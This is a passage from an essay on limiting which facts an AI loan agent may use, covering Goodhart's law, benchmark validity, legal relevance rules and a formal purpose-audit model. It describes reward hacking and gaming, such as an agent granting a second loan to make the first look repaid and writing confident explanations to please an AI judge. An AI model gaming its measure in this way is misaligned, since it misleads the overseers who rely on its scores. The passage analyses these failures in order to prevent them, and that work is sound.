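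A mismatch between target and construct is one of seven flaws they find across the eight cases. They note that social scientists also use imperfect measures, but usually to study groups, whereas a lender uses them to decide about one person, who bears the consequences of an error.

Other flaws would remain even if the target were perfect. An accurate prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision. For example, extra tutoring won't help a student who is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a lender charges a risky borrower a higher rate and so makes default more likely. Upstart has repayment data only for people who received loans, so it can't tell whether those it refused would have repaid.

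Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify each use. Purpose limitation assigns the burden of proof in much the same way.

The health-cost study gives some reason to be less pessimistic, because changing the target removed most of the measured bias. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that such biases are fixable. The alternatives have faults too, as Wang and colleagues partly concede. Hand-written rules are often crude, and human judgment is expensive and inconsistent, but a bank still needs some way to decide about loans. Wang and colleagues' argument is most persuasive as a demand for evidence, since a developer that can't explain how its target relates to its purpose has little basis for calling its system accurate.

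### Goodhart's law

A target can be good enough for describing applicants and still fail when a system optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished:

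- *Regressional:* the measure is only imperfectly correlated with the goal, so choosing high scores also chooses favourable errors.
- *Extremal:* strong optimization reaches unusual cases, where the old correlation no longer holds.
- *Causal:* someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't raise the goal, as when the loan agent grants a second loan so that the first appears repaid.
- *Adversarial:* others with goals of their own exploit the measure, as applicants might by borrowing from friends to make their accounts look healthy.

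A small invented example shows the regressional kind. Let G be an applicant's true ability to repay, in points above or below average, with a standard deviation of 8. The bank sees only a score M = G + e, where the error e is independent of G and has a standard deviation of 6. Both follow a bell curve and average zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general formula, which here becomes

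E[G | M = m] = m × 64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64m.

An applicant who scores 10 points above the mean therefore has, on average, 6.4 points of extra ability and 3.6 points of luck. At 20 points above, the split is 12.8 and 7.2. When the bank accepts only higher scorers, it selects for more luck but also for more ability, so it still gains by being choosier.

Now suppose another scoring method is exactly right for 990 out of 1,000 applicants but, because of a fault in the records, adds 100 points to the scores of the other ten, who are a random subset. The table compares the two methods as the bank approves fewer people.

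| Applicants approved | Bell-curve errors: average true ability | Bell-curve errors: average error | Rare large errors: average true ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 5.1 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Top 10% | 11.2 | 6.3 | 13.0 |
| Top 1% | 17.1 | 9.6 | 0 |

The method with rare large errors does better at first. But when the bank approves only the top 1%, it approves exactly the ten people with faulty records, who are no better than average.

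Mathematical work finds a similar pattern. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors following a bell curve do only mild damage, whereas errors with a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are comparatively common, can make the measure and the goal move in opposite directions among the top scores. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect depends on how the error's tail compares with the goal's. Optimization stays useful while the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail grows heavier, further optimization first stops helping and then does harm.

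Experiments suggest that the harmful case can occur in practice. If independent bell-curve noise were the only problem, true reward would always rise with measured reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that this did not always happen in its tests of reward models, which score the outputs of other AI models.

### Validity in tests of AI systems

Developers choose and improve language models with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Like recorded repayment, a benchmark for "reasoning" is a target that stands for a construct. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used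 statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

One of Bean and colleagues' recommendations is to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", and their examples show both of Messick's faults. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose points for formatting when the test was meant to measure something else. Benchmarks that reuse questions from exams taken without a calculator have the opposite problem. They leave out harder arithmetic, because the examiners picked numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues also describe how a popular benchmark becomes a worse measure over time. Researchers keep the techniques that raise its score, and those techniques come to suit the benchmark instead of the ability it was meant to measure.

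The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it is a better guide to academic habits than to current practice in the leading laboratories. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tries to quantify the problem. It starts from a latent factor model, which treats each benchmark score as partly hidden ability and partly error. If several mathematics benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and this pattern should be distinguishable from the pattern on benchmarks for other abilities. This is better than trusting a benchmark's name. But scores on mathematics benchmarks could also agree because the questions had all leaked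 into the training data, much as the results of tools based on arrests agree with each other.

If a bank asks a language model to judge whether each decision served the stated purpose, instead of choosing a number itself, the judge's verdict is still a measurement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) discusses language models as judges in terms of Jacobs and Wallach's framework. If a judge rates confident explanations more highly, the loan agent will learn to write them.

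### Does validity limit how hard a system optimizes?

A rule requiring evidence of construct validity for every target could have stopped the hospitals from using cost as a measure of need, and it might lead the bank to stop counting refinanced loans as repaid. But the rule applies when someone chooses the target. Once the target is approved, the system searches for the highest score it can find, and the score doesn't show when the evidence of validity no longer applies.

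The evidence may also come from conditions too mild to reveal the measure's faults. In the example with ten faulty records, a bank that checked a random 50 of the 1,000 applicants would have about a 60% chance of finding none of the faults and concluding that its measure was perfect. *Embedded Agency* makes the general point that a measure may show no problems under weak optimization and then fail under strong optimization.

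In Messick's theory, validity belongs to the interpretation of scores, not to the test itself, and it can change with the people and the setting. Evidence from ordinary lending therefore doesn't establish what a score means after a powerful search has pushed it to an extreme. On this reading, a validity requirement does limit optimization, because the target may be used only where evidence supports it. Someone still has to work out where that limit lies and build it into the system.

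One way to build it in is a quantilizer, described in *Embedded Agency*, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of options instead of taking the best. The fraction matters a great deal. With the ten faulty records, the average true ability is 13 points when picking from the top 10% and zero when picking from the top 1%.

Another way is to stop optimizing the target when the goal stops improving. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the damage from going on too long as the drop in true reward from its peak to its level at full optimization. Experimenters can calculate this drop because they set the true reward themselves. A bank can't calculate it, but it could ask a random sample of borrowers whether repaying caused them hardship.

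Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check for coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, that supports the test as a measure of ability, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. The bank could likewise watch whether its interview results improve along with the agent's score. It would have to keep the interviews out of the agent's training, because they would stop being an independent check once the agent optimized for them.

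Even a perfect target wouldn't determine which facts the agent may use. The agent would still refuse people who applied after midnight if it had a flawless measure of repayment, because fewer of them repay.

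## Deciding which considerations count: relevance rules in law

Courts have long decided which facts an official may take into account. Parliament gives a minister or a council a power for some purpose, and a person harmed by a decision can ask a court to cancel it because the official relied on the wrong considerations. The court examines the official's reasons rather than deciding the matter afresh, so this part of administrative law is a close model for limiting what a decision-maker weighs. Trial courts also have rules about what evidence a jury may hear and what the jury may conclude from it.

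### What an official must, may and must not weigh

English law sorts the considerations an official might weigh into three categories, which Lord Justice Simon Brown set out in 1995 and the UK Supreme Court endorsed in its 2020 judgment on a third runway at Heathrow. A statute can make a consideration mandatory or forbidden, either expressly or by implication, and all others are optional. If the EU's consumer credit directive were the statute and the loan agent were the official, income and expenses would be mandatory, health data would be forbidden, and an applicant's years in the same job would probably be optional.

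The optional category is large. In the Heathrow case, environmental groups argued that the transport secretary had unlawfully disregarded the Paris Agreement on climate change when adopting a policy that supported the runway. The court treated the agreement as an optional consideration because it was a treaty outside domestic law. It found that the minister had considered the agreement and rationally concluded that the UK's own climate legislation covered it sufficiently. Officials don't have to consider everything that might be relevant, and they may think about an optional consideration and give it no weight. A court intervenes only when a consideration was so obviously material that leaving it out was irrational.

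An optimizer has no real equivalent of a consideration that a decision-maker may take into account but need not. An official who may consider an applicant's years in the same job can also ignore them. An optimizer uses whatever raises its score, so permission to use a fact is in practice an instruction to use it. Anyone who copies the legal scheme for an AI system would therefore have to decide whether to allow many facts, such as the time of an application, that a statute can safely leave to an official's judgment.

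### Reading the categories off a purpose

Statutes seldom list the considerations they forbid, so judges infer them from the statute's purpose. The leading English example is a dispute over milk prices. Dairy farmers in England and Wales had to sell their milk to a board that paid different prices in different regions, partly because of transport costs. Farmers in the south-east received 1.19 pence a gallon more than those in the far west and thought the difference should be about 3½ pence. Most board members represented farmers who would have lost money from the change. The south-eastern farmers complained to the minister of agriculture, who could refer complaints to an investigating committee. He declined to refer theirs, and an official wrote that he had "unfettered discretion" to refuse.

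In *R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed. Lord Reid held that Parliament must have granted the discretion in order to promote "the policy and objects of the Act", which a court determines by reading the Act as a whole. The minister had objected that the complaint raised wide issues, but the Act allowed him to amend or revoke the whole milk scheme after a committee's report, so Parliament must have expected committees to consider such issues. Lord Reid accepted that the minister could still refuse to act on the committee's report if he thought other public interests outweighed the farmers'. The court ruled out some reasons for refusing an investigation without deciding what milk should cost. Eight days after the judgment, the minister told Parliament that he was sending the complaint to the committee (Hansard,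 1968).

A statute's purpose can also make a consideration mandatory. *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, a 1986 case note in the *Federal Law Review*, describes an Australian High Court decision that began with an Aboriginal land claim in an area where a mining company had found uranium. The company answered the commissioner hearing the claim so vaguely that he placed the deposit in the middle of the area. He recommended granting land that included the eastern corner, where the deposit actually was. The company then told the minister the true location. But the office changed hands twice, and the minister who finally decided approved the grant after his officials gave him a summary that omitted the true location.

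The High Court held unanimously that he had to consider the harm to the company, because the Act required the commissioner to comment on such harm, and that he had to use the most current information about it. Narrowing an AI system's inputs can exclude this kind of information. If the bank protects applicants' privacy by giving its agent a short summary of each bank statement, and the summary omits that a salary stopped last month, the agent will lack information its purpose requires.

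Justice Mason also explained that when a statute grants a discretion with no apparent limits, the considerations a decision-maker may take into account are also unlimited, except for any limits implied by the statute's subject matter, scope and purpose. A court applying this principle starts by allowing every consideration and then removes those the purpose rules out. The proposal for AI systems has a much stricter default, since it allows only the considerations the purpose calls for. The case law gives little guidance on how to make decisions under that default.

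Judges who agree on the method can still disagree about the result. Simon Brown described the three categories in a case about stag hunting. According to Casemine's *R v. Somerset CC Ex p. Fewings (Quantock Staghounds)*, Somerset County Council voted 26 to 22 to ban deer hunting on about 148 acres of common land it owned, mainly because the majority of councillors thought it cruel. The statute let the council manage land for "the benefit, improvement or development of their area". Two of the three appeal judges held the ban unlawful because the council had behaved like a private landowner instead of applying the statutory test. Simon Brown, dissenting, thought the statute's words were broad enough to cover ethical objections to cruelty.

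The whole dispute depended on the meaning of "benefit", which is about as vague as "ability to repay". The majority did not rule out the council lawfully adopting a similar ban on proper grounds.

American courts apply a similar test to federal agencies. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that an agency normally acts unlawfully if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that is implausible or contradicts the evidence. The road safety agency had withdrawn a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, on the grounds that people would detach the seatbelts. The court found that this was at most a reason to stop accepting detachable belts, and that the agency had not written one sentence about requiring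 airbags alone.

The manufacturers' lawyers offered several reasons against airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The court refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them when it made its decision. A similar rule would help with the loan agent, since someone can nearly always think of a respectable explanation for a refusal afterwards. The bank would have to defend the decision on the grounds the agent recorded at the time, though those might still not be the grounds that produced it.

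### Relevant facts and an improper purpose

An official who considers only relevant facts still acts unlawfully if they use a power for an aim it was not meant to serve. Lawyers call this an improper purpose. In the milk case, an official had told the farmers that the minister would bear in mind that people would expect him to act on the committee's findings if it upheld their complaint. That prediction was probably accurate, but Lord Reid said that avoiding an embarrassing situation would plainly be a bad reason for refusing an investigation, because the power existed so that such complaints could be examined.

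*C G Fry & Son Limited v Secretary of State* (2025), a planning case, shows how narrow a purpose can be. A developer had permission in principle for 650 homes in Somerset, subject to conditions that required the council to approve details such as drainage and tree protection. Five years later, the government's nature adviser warned that phosphates from new housing could damage a protected wetland downstream. The council then withheld approval of details for 190 of the homes. Lord Sales, writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, held that the council had no power to do so. Under a condition about trees, a council may judge how well a scheme protects trees, but it may not reject "a perfectly acceptable tree protection scheme" to promote some other objective.

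Lord Sales accepted that the council could properly have considered the wetland when it first decided whether to allow the homes. The same fact could therefore count at one stage but not at a later one. The result would have been different for another class of protected sites, where legislation requires an environmental assessment at the later stages too. An AI agent's work also consists of many steps, and the judgment suggests giving each step its own purpose. An agent allowed to study an applicant's spending to decide on a loan would not thereby be allowed to consider it when deciding how quickly to answer the applicant's complaint.

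Mixed motives make improper purposes harder to judge. In a case from the 1980s, the Inner London Education Authority had paid for an advertising campaign with two aims. One was to inform Londoners about education spending, which was within its powers. The other was to persuade them to oppose the government's limits on that spending, which was not. The judge held the campaign unlawful because the wish to persuade had materially influenced the decision. It did not have to be the only motive, or even the main one. An agent would fail the same test if it approved a second loan partly because the borrower can afford it and partly because the loan will make the first one look repaid. But the judge could rely on the authority's documents, while the only evidence of the agent's motive might be how its score changes with its decisions.

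### Why relevance alone excludes little

Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in federal courts, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that fact matters to the case (US Government Publishing Office, *Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2023). Evidence meets the first condition if it is more likely to turn up when the fact is true than when it is false, or the reverse.

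The timestamps in the loan example pass easily. Of the 100 applicants, six would default, and two of those six applied after midnight. Of the 94 who would repay, 18 did. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

(2/6) / (18/94) ≈ 1.74,

so a night-time application is 1.74 times as likely from someone who would default. Rule 401 requires only that the ratio differ from 1, and a ratio of 1.01 would do. As The Evidence Code's *FRE 401 Test for Relevant Evidence* explains to litigants, relevance is a low threshold, and lawyers usually fight about admissibility under Rule 403 instead.

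Tobias Berg and colleagues reported in *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020) that ten simple pieces of data customers left at a German online shop, including the time of purchase, the type of device and the email provider, predicted unpaid bills slightly better than a credit bureau's score. A bank that told its AI agent to use anything relevant to repayment would have excluded almost nothing.

When judges exclude evidence from a trial, they usually do so under other rules. Rule 403 lets a judge keep out relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), prosecutors had to prove that a man accused of illegally possessing a gun had an earlier conviction for a serious crime. He offered to admit that he had one, without naming it. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted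 the offer, because the name of the crime, an assault causing serious injury, added prejudice but almost no proof. By the same reasoning, the bank could give its agent a monthly spending total instead of every payment, if the total is nearly as informative.

Rule 404 bars lawyers from using a defendant's character to argue that he probably committed the crime, and from using his earlier crimes as evidence of that character. They may use an earlier crime for another purpose, such as proving a motive or a plan. Suppose a man accused of opening a safe had burgled the same office before. The jury may hear about the earlier burglary because it shows that he knew the combination, but it may not infer his guilt from his being the sort of person who burgles offices.

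When evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, Rule 105 requires the judge, if a party asks, to restrict it to the proper purpose and instruct the jury accordingly. This is called limited admissibility, and the loan agent needs something very similar for the payments to a cancer clinic, which should count towards the applicant's monthly expenses but not as a sign of illness. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether jurors can follow such instructions.

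Only some of the reasons for these rules apply to machines. Justice Robert Jackson explained in *Michelson v. United States* (1948) that courts exclude evidence of a defendant's bad character, although it is relevant, because it would "weigh too much with the jury". That justification would be much weaker for a system that weighed such evidence accurately. Other rules exclude evidence for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Courts keep out a client's confession to a lawyer, which may be excellent evidence, so that people can speak freely to their lawyers. A ban on health data in lending is closer to this second kind of rule, so better predictions do not weaken the case for it.

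### Can a rule of exclusion solve the relevance problem?

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a general reason why relevance is hard to limit. He argued that ordinary reasoning resembles the testing of scientific theories, in which any fact may turn out to bear on any other, a property he called isotropy. For example, a volcanic eruption in Iceland could bear on a loan in Spain if the applicant works for an airline. Fodor added that the support for a belief depends on all of a person's beliefs, including how simple they are together, so nobody can assess relevance one pair of facts at a time.

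Fodor contrasted such reasoning with perception. In one illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Fodor concluded that the visual system has no access to what the viewer knows. A mind can contain parts that work from a restricted set of information, but those parts can't use the rest to correct themselves. Similarly, a loan agent that sees only income, expenses and debts will reason only from those facts, but it can't use other information to correct its mistakes.

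A partial reply to Fodor, from statistics, is that a fact that is relevant on its own may add nothing once other facts are known. If a job title predicts repayment only because it predicts income, an agent that already knows the income can ignore the title. Well-chosen permitted inputs can therefore make many excluded ones redundant, but rarely all of them. In the example, the night-time applicants had the same income and debts as everyone else, yet the timestamp still predicted repayment.

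In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a different way to limit reasons. He defined an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act for certain other reasons. One of his examples is Colin, who has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only in the son's interests. An expensive school would prevent Colin from giving up his job to write a book. This is a real reason against the school, but because of the promise he should not act on it. The promise removes the book from the comparison, however much Colin wants to write it, whereas a stronger reason would only outweigh it. Raz later clarified that Colin may still think about the book, as long as it isn't a reason for which he acts.

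Exclusionary reasons solve one part of Fodor's problem. A test of relevance fails because almost everything is relevant, but an exclusionary rule can forbid the decision-maker to act on a fact even when it is relevant. The bank can accept that serious illness affects repayment, and it doesn't have to work out by how much, because the rule excludes illness however large the effect is.

The other part of the problem returns when someone has to apply the exclusion. Because anything may bear on anything else, a long enough chain of inference can turn an excluded reason into a permitted one. Suppose Colin reasons that writing the book would make him happier, that a happier father is better for a child, and that the cheaper school is therefore in his son's interests. He has arguably kept to the wording of his promise but defeated its purpose. Likewise, the instruction "Judge ability to repay" lets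 illness back in through its effect on earnings.

An exclusion that names the facts themselves, such as "do not act on a diagnosis, whatever it bears on", blocks that chain. But exclusions like this again form a list of prohibitions, and any such list has gaps. Raz's idea therefore works better for a few named exclusions than for a general instruction to act only on reasons that serve the purpose.

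Fodor was also writing about what to believe, while Raz was writing about what to do. The loan agent does both, because it estimates a probability and then acts on it. For a night-time applicant, it estimates 90% if it uses the timestamp, just below the bank's break-even point, and 94% if it doesn't, just above. An exclusionary rule would require the agent to approve the loan even though it has information showing that the bank should expect to lose money. Jurors are in a similar position when a judge tells them to ignore a confession that has made them feel sure of a defendant's guilt. This is coherent, provided that everyone understands the 94% as an estimate from permitted evidence and not as the agent's best guess.

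Some philosophers doubt that exclusion differs in kind from weighing. Stephen Perry argued that a person can have second-order reasons to give a consideration more or less weight than it seems to deserve, and that exclusion is the extreme case of giving it none. Such adjustments could be useful for a machine, for example to make an agent give old debts less weight without ignoring them. But they would be much harder to audit than exclusion, because an inspector would have to check how much the debts affected a decision instead of whether they affected it at all.

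### Rules that already apply to automated decisions

Legislators and judges have already set limits of this sort on automated decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the use of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that the tool improperly used his sex as a factor.

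The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges may consider the scores when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community, and what conditions to set for probation. They may not use the scores to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also include a warning to judges about the tool's limitations, including that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

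This is limited admissibility applied to a machine's output, but deciding whether to divert someone from prison is hard to separate from deciding whether to imprison them. A judge who relies on a high score to find someone too dangerous for supervision in the community is using it as permitted, but that finding largely settles whether to imprison them, which the score may not be used to decide. Requiring independent reasons for the sentence helps only a little, because most criminal cases contain enough facts to support a range of sentences.

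The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive instead restricts the information a lender may use in its assessment. Article 18 requires the information to be necessary and proportionate to the loan, a test much like data minimisation. It also bars data from social networks and specially protected data, such as health data, even if they would improve the lender's prediction. The ban on health data is hard to apply to bank statements, which list payments to clinics alongside rent.

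Another provision of the directive limits the use of information by both purpose and time. Member states must prevent insurers from using a past cancer diagnosis for insurance linked to a consumer loan once a set period has passed since treatment ended. Each state chooses the period, which can be no longer than 15 years. A diagnosis can still have some statistical value after that, so a rule based only on relevance could not guarantee former patients a point at which it stops counting against them.

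Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. It also bans such scoring if the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, even within the same context. A landlord who rejected tenants because of a score built from their library fines and arguments in online games would probably violate Article 5.

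However, "unrelated" is a test of relevance, and a landlord with enough data could show that library fines predict late rent. The ban therefore works only if courts decide whether contexts are related based on what people use them for, rather than whether the data correlate. Under the Act's preamble, the ban should not affect lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose, which protects ordinary credit scoring. The loan agent's treatment of illness would fall mainly under the credit directive and data protection law.

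### The limits of an agent's authority

A bank or a user who gives an AI agent a task usually writes far less than a legislature does. Agency law deals with similar gaps in the instructions people give each other. It applies when one person (the agent), such as an employee or broker, acts on behalf of another (the principal). In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use it to identify what could go wrong with AI agents, although they oppose simply treating software as a human agent.

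An agent's actual authority includes what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, beyond the literal instruction. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose employer says at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then gets on the phone. Couriers are available for $75, $100 and $150. The assistant has authority to choose the $150 courier only if it is reasonable to believe that the employer would want that, given the urgency. A court would infer the limits of the assistant's authority from the purpose of the errand, much as Lord Reid inferred limits from the purpose of the milk legislation.

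Desai and Riedl would enforce many limits through APIs, the interfaces programs use to request services from each other. A shop's API can reject an order that breaks its rules, whatever the AI agent's goal. They also argue that computer scientists have neglected human agents' duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and should include these duties when training AI systems to follow people's values.

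A duty of loyalty would help prevent an assistant from steering its user towards a lender who pays the assistant's developer a commission. It would do less to protect the user's sister, whose messages about her divorce the assistant found while looking for payslips. Agents owe loyalty to their principals, and human agents normally have to pass on useful information unless they owe someone else a duty of confidentiality. A loyal assistant would therefore have a reason to use the sister's messages, so a rule against using them would have to come from something other than its duty to the user.

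## Defining when information is used for a purpose: a formal model

Enforcing a rule against using a fact requires a test for whether someone has used it, and an agent's own record of its reasons is not reliable evidence. The computer scientists Michael Carl Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing built a test from the mathematics of planning. They first defined when an action is for a purpose, and later extended the definition to the use of information.

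### Actions as parts of a plan

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) describes a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice with a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. The doctor X-rays a patient and sends the medical record to the practice. US health privacy law allows this if it is for treatment, but the doctor also stands to profit, so an auditor wants to know whether the doctor sent the record for treatment or for profit.

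Their account treats a purpose as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how well it serves the purpose. For treatment, the number might be the quality of the diagnosis. The auditor models the hospital as a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning with five parts:

- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is unclear";
- a set of actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action;
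- the reward function;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A strategy chooses an action for every state. It is optimal if it maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rᵢ is the reward at step i. An action is for a purpose if the agent chooses it as part of an optimal strategy for that purpose, and the strategy has no redundant actions.

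In the hospital model, a diagnosis is worth 12. The X-ray alone reveals the problem 90% of the time. Otherwise, the doctor has to send the record to the practice, whose test works 80% of the time. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. If the X-ray reveals the problem, diagnosing immediately scores 12, while sending the record first scores 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so sending it is not for treatment. If the X-ray does not reveal the problem, sending the record scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and giving up scores 0, so sending it is for treatment, even if the test fails.

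The ban on redundant actions rules out steps that don't improve the score. Without it, an optimal strategy could include sending the record after the diagnosis, since that wouldn't lower the score. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add a "stop" action worth zero and reject any strategy that continues when an equally good one would have stopped. They don't require an action to be necessary. If the doctor could have ordered an MRI scan instead, neither option was necessary, but whichever one the doctor chose was for the diagnosis.

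This definition excludes far more than a test of relevance does, because an action that helps isn't for the purpose if another would help more. For example, a doctor with access to a regional database of medical records can read the record of someone who might become a patient, or study medical literature, which would improve the care of every patient. In simulations where a typical person in the database had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeking treatment, reading that person's record counted as for treatment only if it would improve their care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. Almost any medical record is relevant to treating the person it describes, but reading it would very rarely be for treatment under this definition.

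### Do people understand "purpose" this way?

Earlier software for enforcing privacy policies tended to treat an action as a violation if it did not further the permitted purpose. To compare this view with their own, Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They analysed 187 of the 207 completed questionnaires, leaving out people who got basic facts about the scenarios wrong.

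Participants read about a case worker who shared a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital's policy allowed this only for the purpose of treating the patient. The four scenarios differed in what the case worker was planning and in whether the specialist succeeded. The table shows how many participants thought the case worker had obeyed the policy.

| Case worker's only goal | Treatment succeeded | Treatment failed |
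|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | 97% | 95% |
| Reducing the hospital's costs | 24% | 17% |

The plan mattered much more than the result. This is good evidence against requiring an action to succeed, but weaker evidence for the full definition, because participants weren't told whether the case worker's plan was the best one available. Tschantz and colleagues also acknowledge that mentioning plans may have prompted participants to think about them. Participants were also told what the case worker wanted, which an auditor would have to work out.

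The requirement that a plan be optimal is probably the least realistic part of the model. In an earlier version, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) concede that this requirement holds people to too high a standard. A doctor who honestly chose the second-best test would look like a violator. If a policy instead forbade acting for profit, a doctor who pursued profit clumsily could escape detection. AI agents don't plan perfectly either, so an auditor could make both mistakes about them.

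Agents that pursue several purposes at once are a further difficulty. The 2011 paper describes a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. He has time for both only if he flies. One test of whether a flight was for a given purpose is whether he would still have taken it without that purpose. Without the lecture he would have driven to New York, so by this test his flight to New York was for the lecture, and the lecture's hosts should apparently pay for it. Tschantz and colleagues found this result counterintuitive and left the problem open. The same problem would arise for any AI agent trained on a score that combines several aims, such as accuracy, speed and cost.

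### Ignoring a fact by merging observations

The 2012 definition covers visible actions, such as sending a record, but not what someone does with a fact after seeing it. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) takes up this problem with the example of an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. The network may still open a visitor's database record for other reasons, and that record includes gender.

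The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the state directly. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of possible observations, O, and a function ν that gives the probability of each observation after each action. The agent assigns a probability to every state and revises these probabilities with each new observation.

On this account, an agent uses information when it acts on a distinction. It ignores a fact if it plans as though it couldn't tell apart any two observations that differ only in that fact. To model this, the auditor groups observations that differ only in forbidden information. This produces a merged process, in which the groups replace the original observations and each group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. For example, if gender is forbidden, an agent that sees the record "woman, no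 ad shown yet" revises its beliefs as if it had seen only "any gender entry or none, no ad shown yet".

The network can show one of three ads. These are the rewards, which could stand for the rate at which people click:

| Ad | Shown to a woman | Shown to a man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Ad 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ad 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Only the first ad a visitor sees earns anything. Looking up the visitor's record earns nothing and takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The network believes that women and men are equally likely to visit and that its database is accurate. Suppose the database is also complete.

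1. *Without the restriction,* the network can look up the visitor's gender and then show ad 1 to a woman or ad 3 to a man. This scores 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Showing ad 2 straight away would score only 7, so the network looks up the record.
2. *With the restriction,* looking up the record reveals nothing the network may use. The best ad afterwards would still be ad 2, for a score of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The network does better to show ad 2 straight away, for a score of 7.

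The network therefore loses 1.1 per visitor by keeping the promise. If the database had missing entries, equally often for women and men, looking up the record would be worthwhile only if more than about 39% of entries were filled in.

Merging observations doesn't change the network's general beliefs. If more than two thirds of its visitors were women, ad 1 would have the highest average reward and the network would show it to everyone. Men would get the ad that suits them least, even though the network hadn't used anyone's gender. Merging also removes only the record of gender, so a network with access to shopping histories might still infer a visitor's gender from them.

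The auditor has to decide which distinctions the promise forbids. The promise might forbid telling "woman" from "man" but still allow the network to notice that an entry is blank. If most visitors with blank entries were women, the network could then show ad 1 to every visitor with a blank entry. A bank would similarly have to decide whether its loan agent may notice that an applicant has withheld a document.

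Merging observations would also enforce an exclusionary rule for the loan applications sent after midnight. An agent that treated all timestamps as the same observation would approve those applicants along with the rest.

### Ignoring a fact and acting as if one had

Tschantz and colleagues define compliance in two ways. Under the cognitive definition, an agent complies if it chooses its strategy by optimizing the merged process, and so plans without using the forbidden fact. Under the behaviorist definition, it complies if its actions match those of some optimal strategy for the merged process, however it chose them.

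Suppose the network shows ad 2 because that advertiser pays it a secret commission. The network satisfies the behaviorist definition, since an agent that ignored gender would have shown the same ad, but it fails the cognitive one, because it wasn't planning for the stated purpose. Some auditors may not mind, since the visitor sees the same ad either way. The difference matters more for an AI system, because an auditor usually wants to know how the system will behave next month, and a network that follows commissions will change its ads when the commissions change.

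An auditor who sees only actions and observations can't check the cognitive definition. For the behaviorist one, Tschantz and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Audit, that goes through a log of what the agent saw and did:

1. Build the merged process from the auditor's model and the list of forbidden distinctions.
2. Calculate upper and lower bounds on the best score an agent could expect from any set of beliefs. An exact figure may be impossible to compute.
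3. Take the next action in the log and calculate an upper bound on the score it could lead to. If this falls below the lower bound on the best score, report a violation.
4. Otherwise, revise the beliefs as if the agent had seen only the merged observation, and return to step 3.

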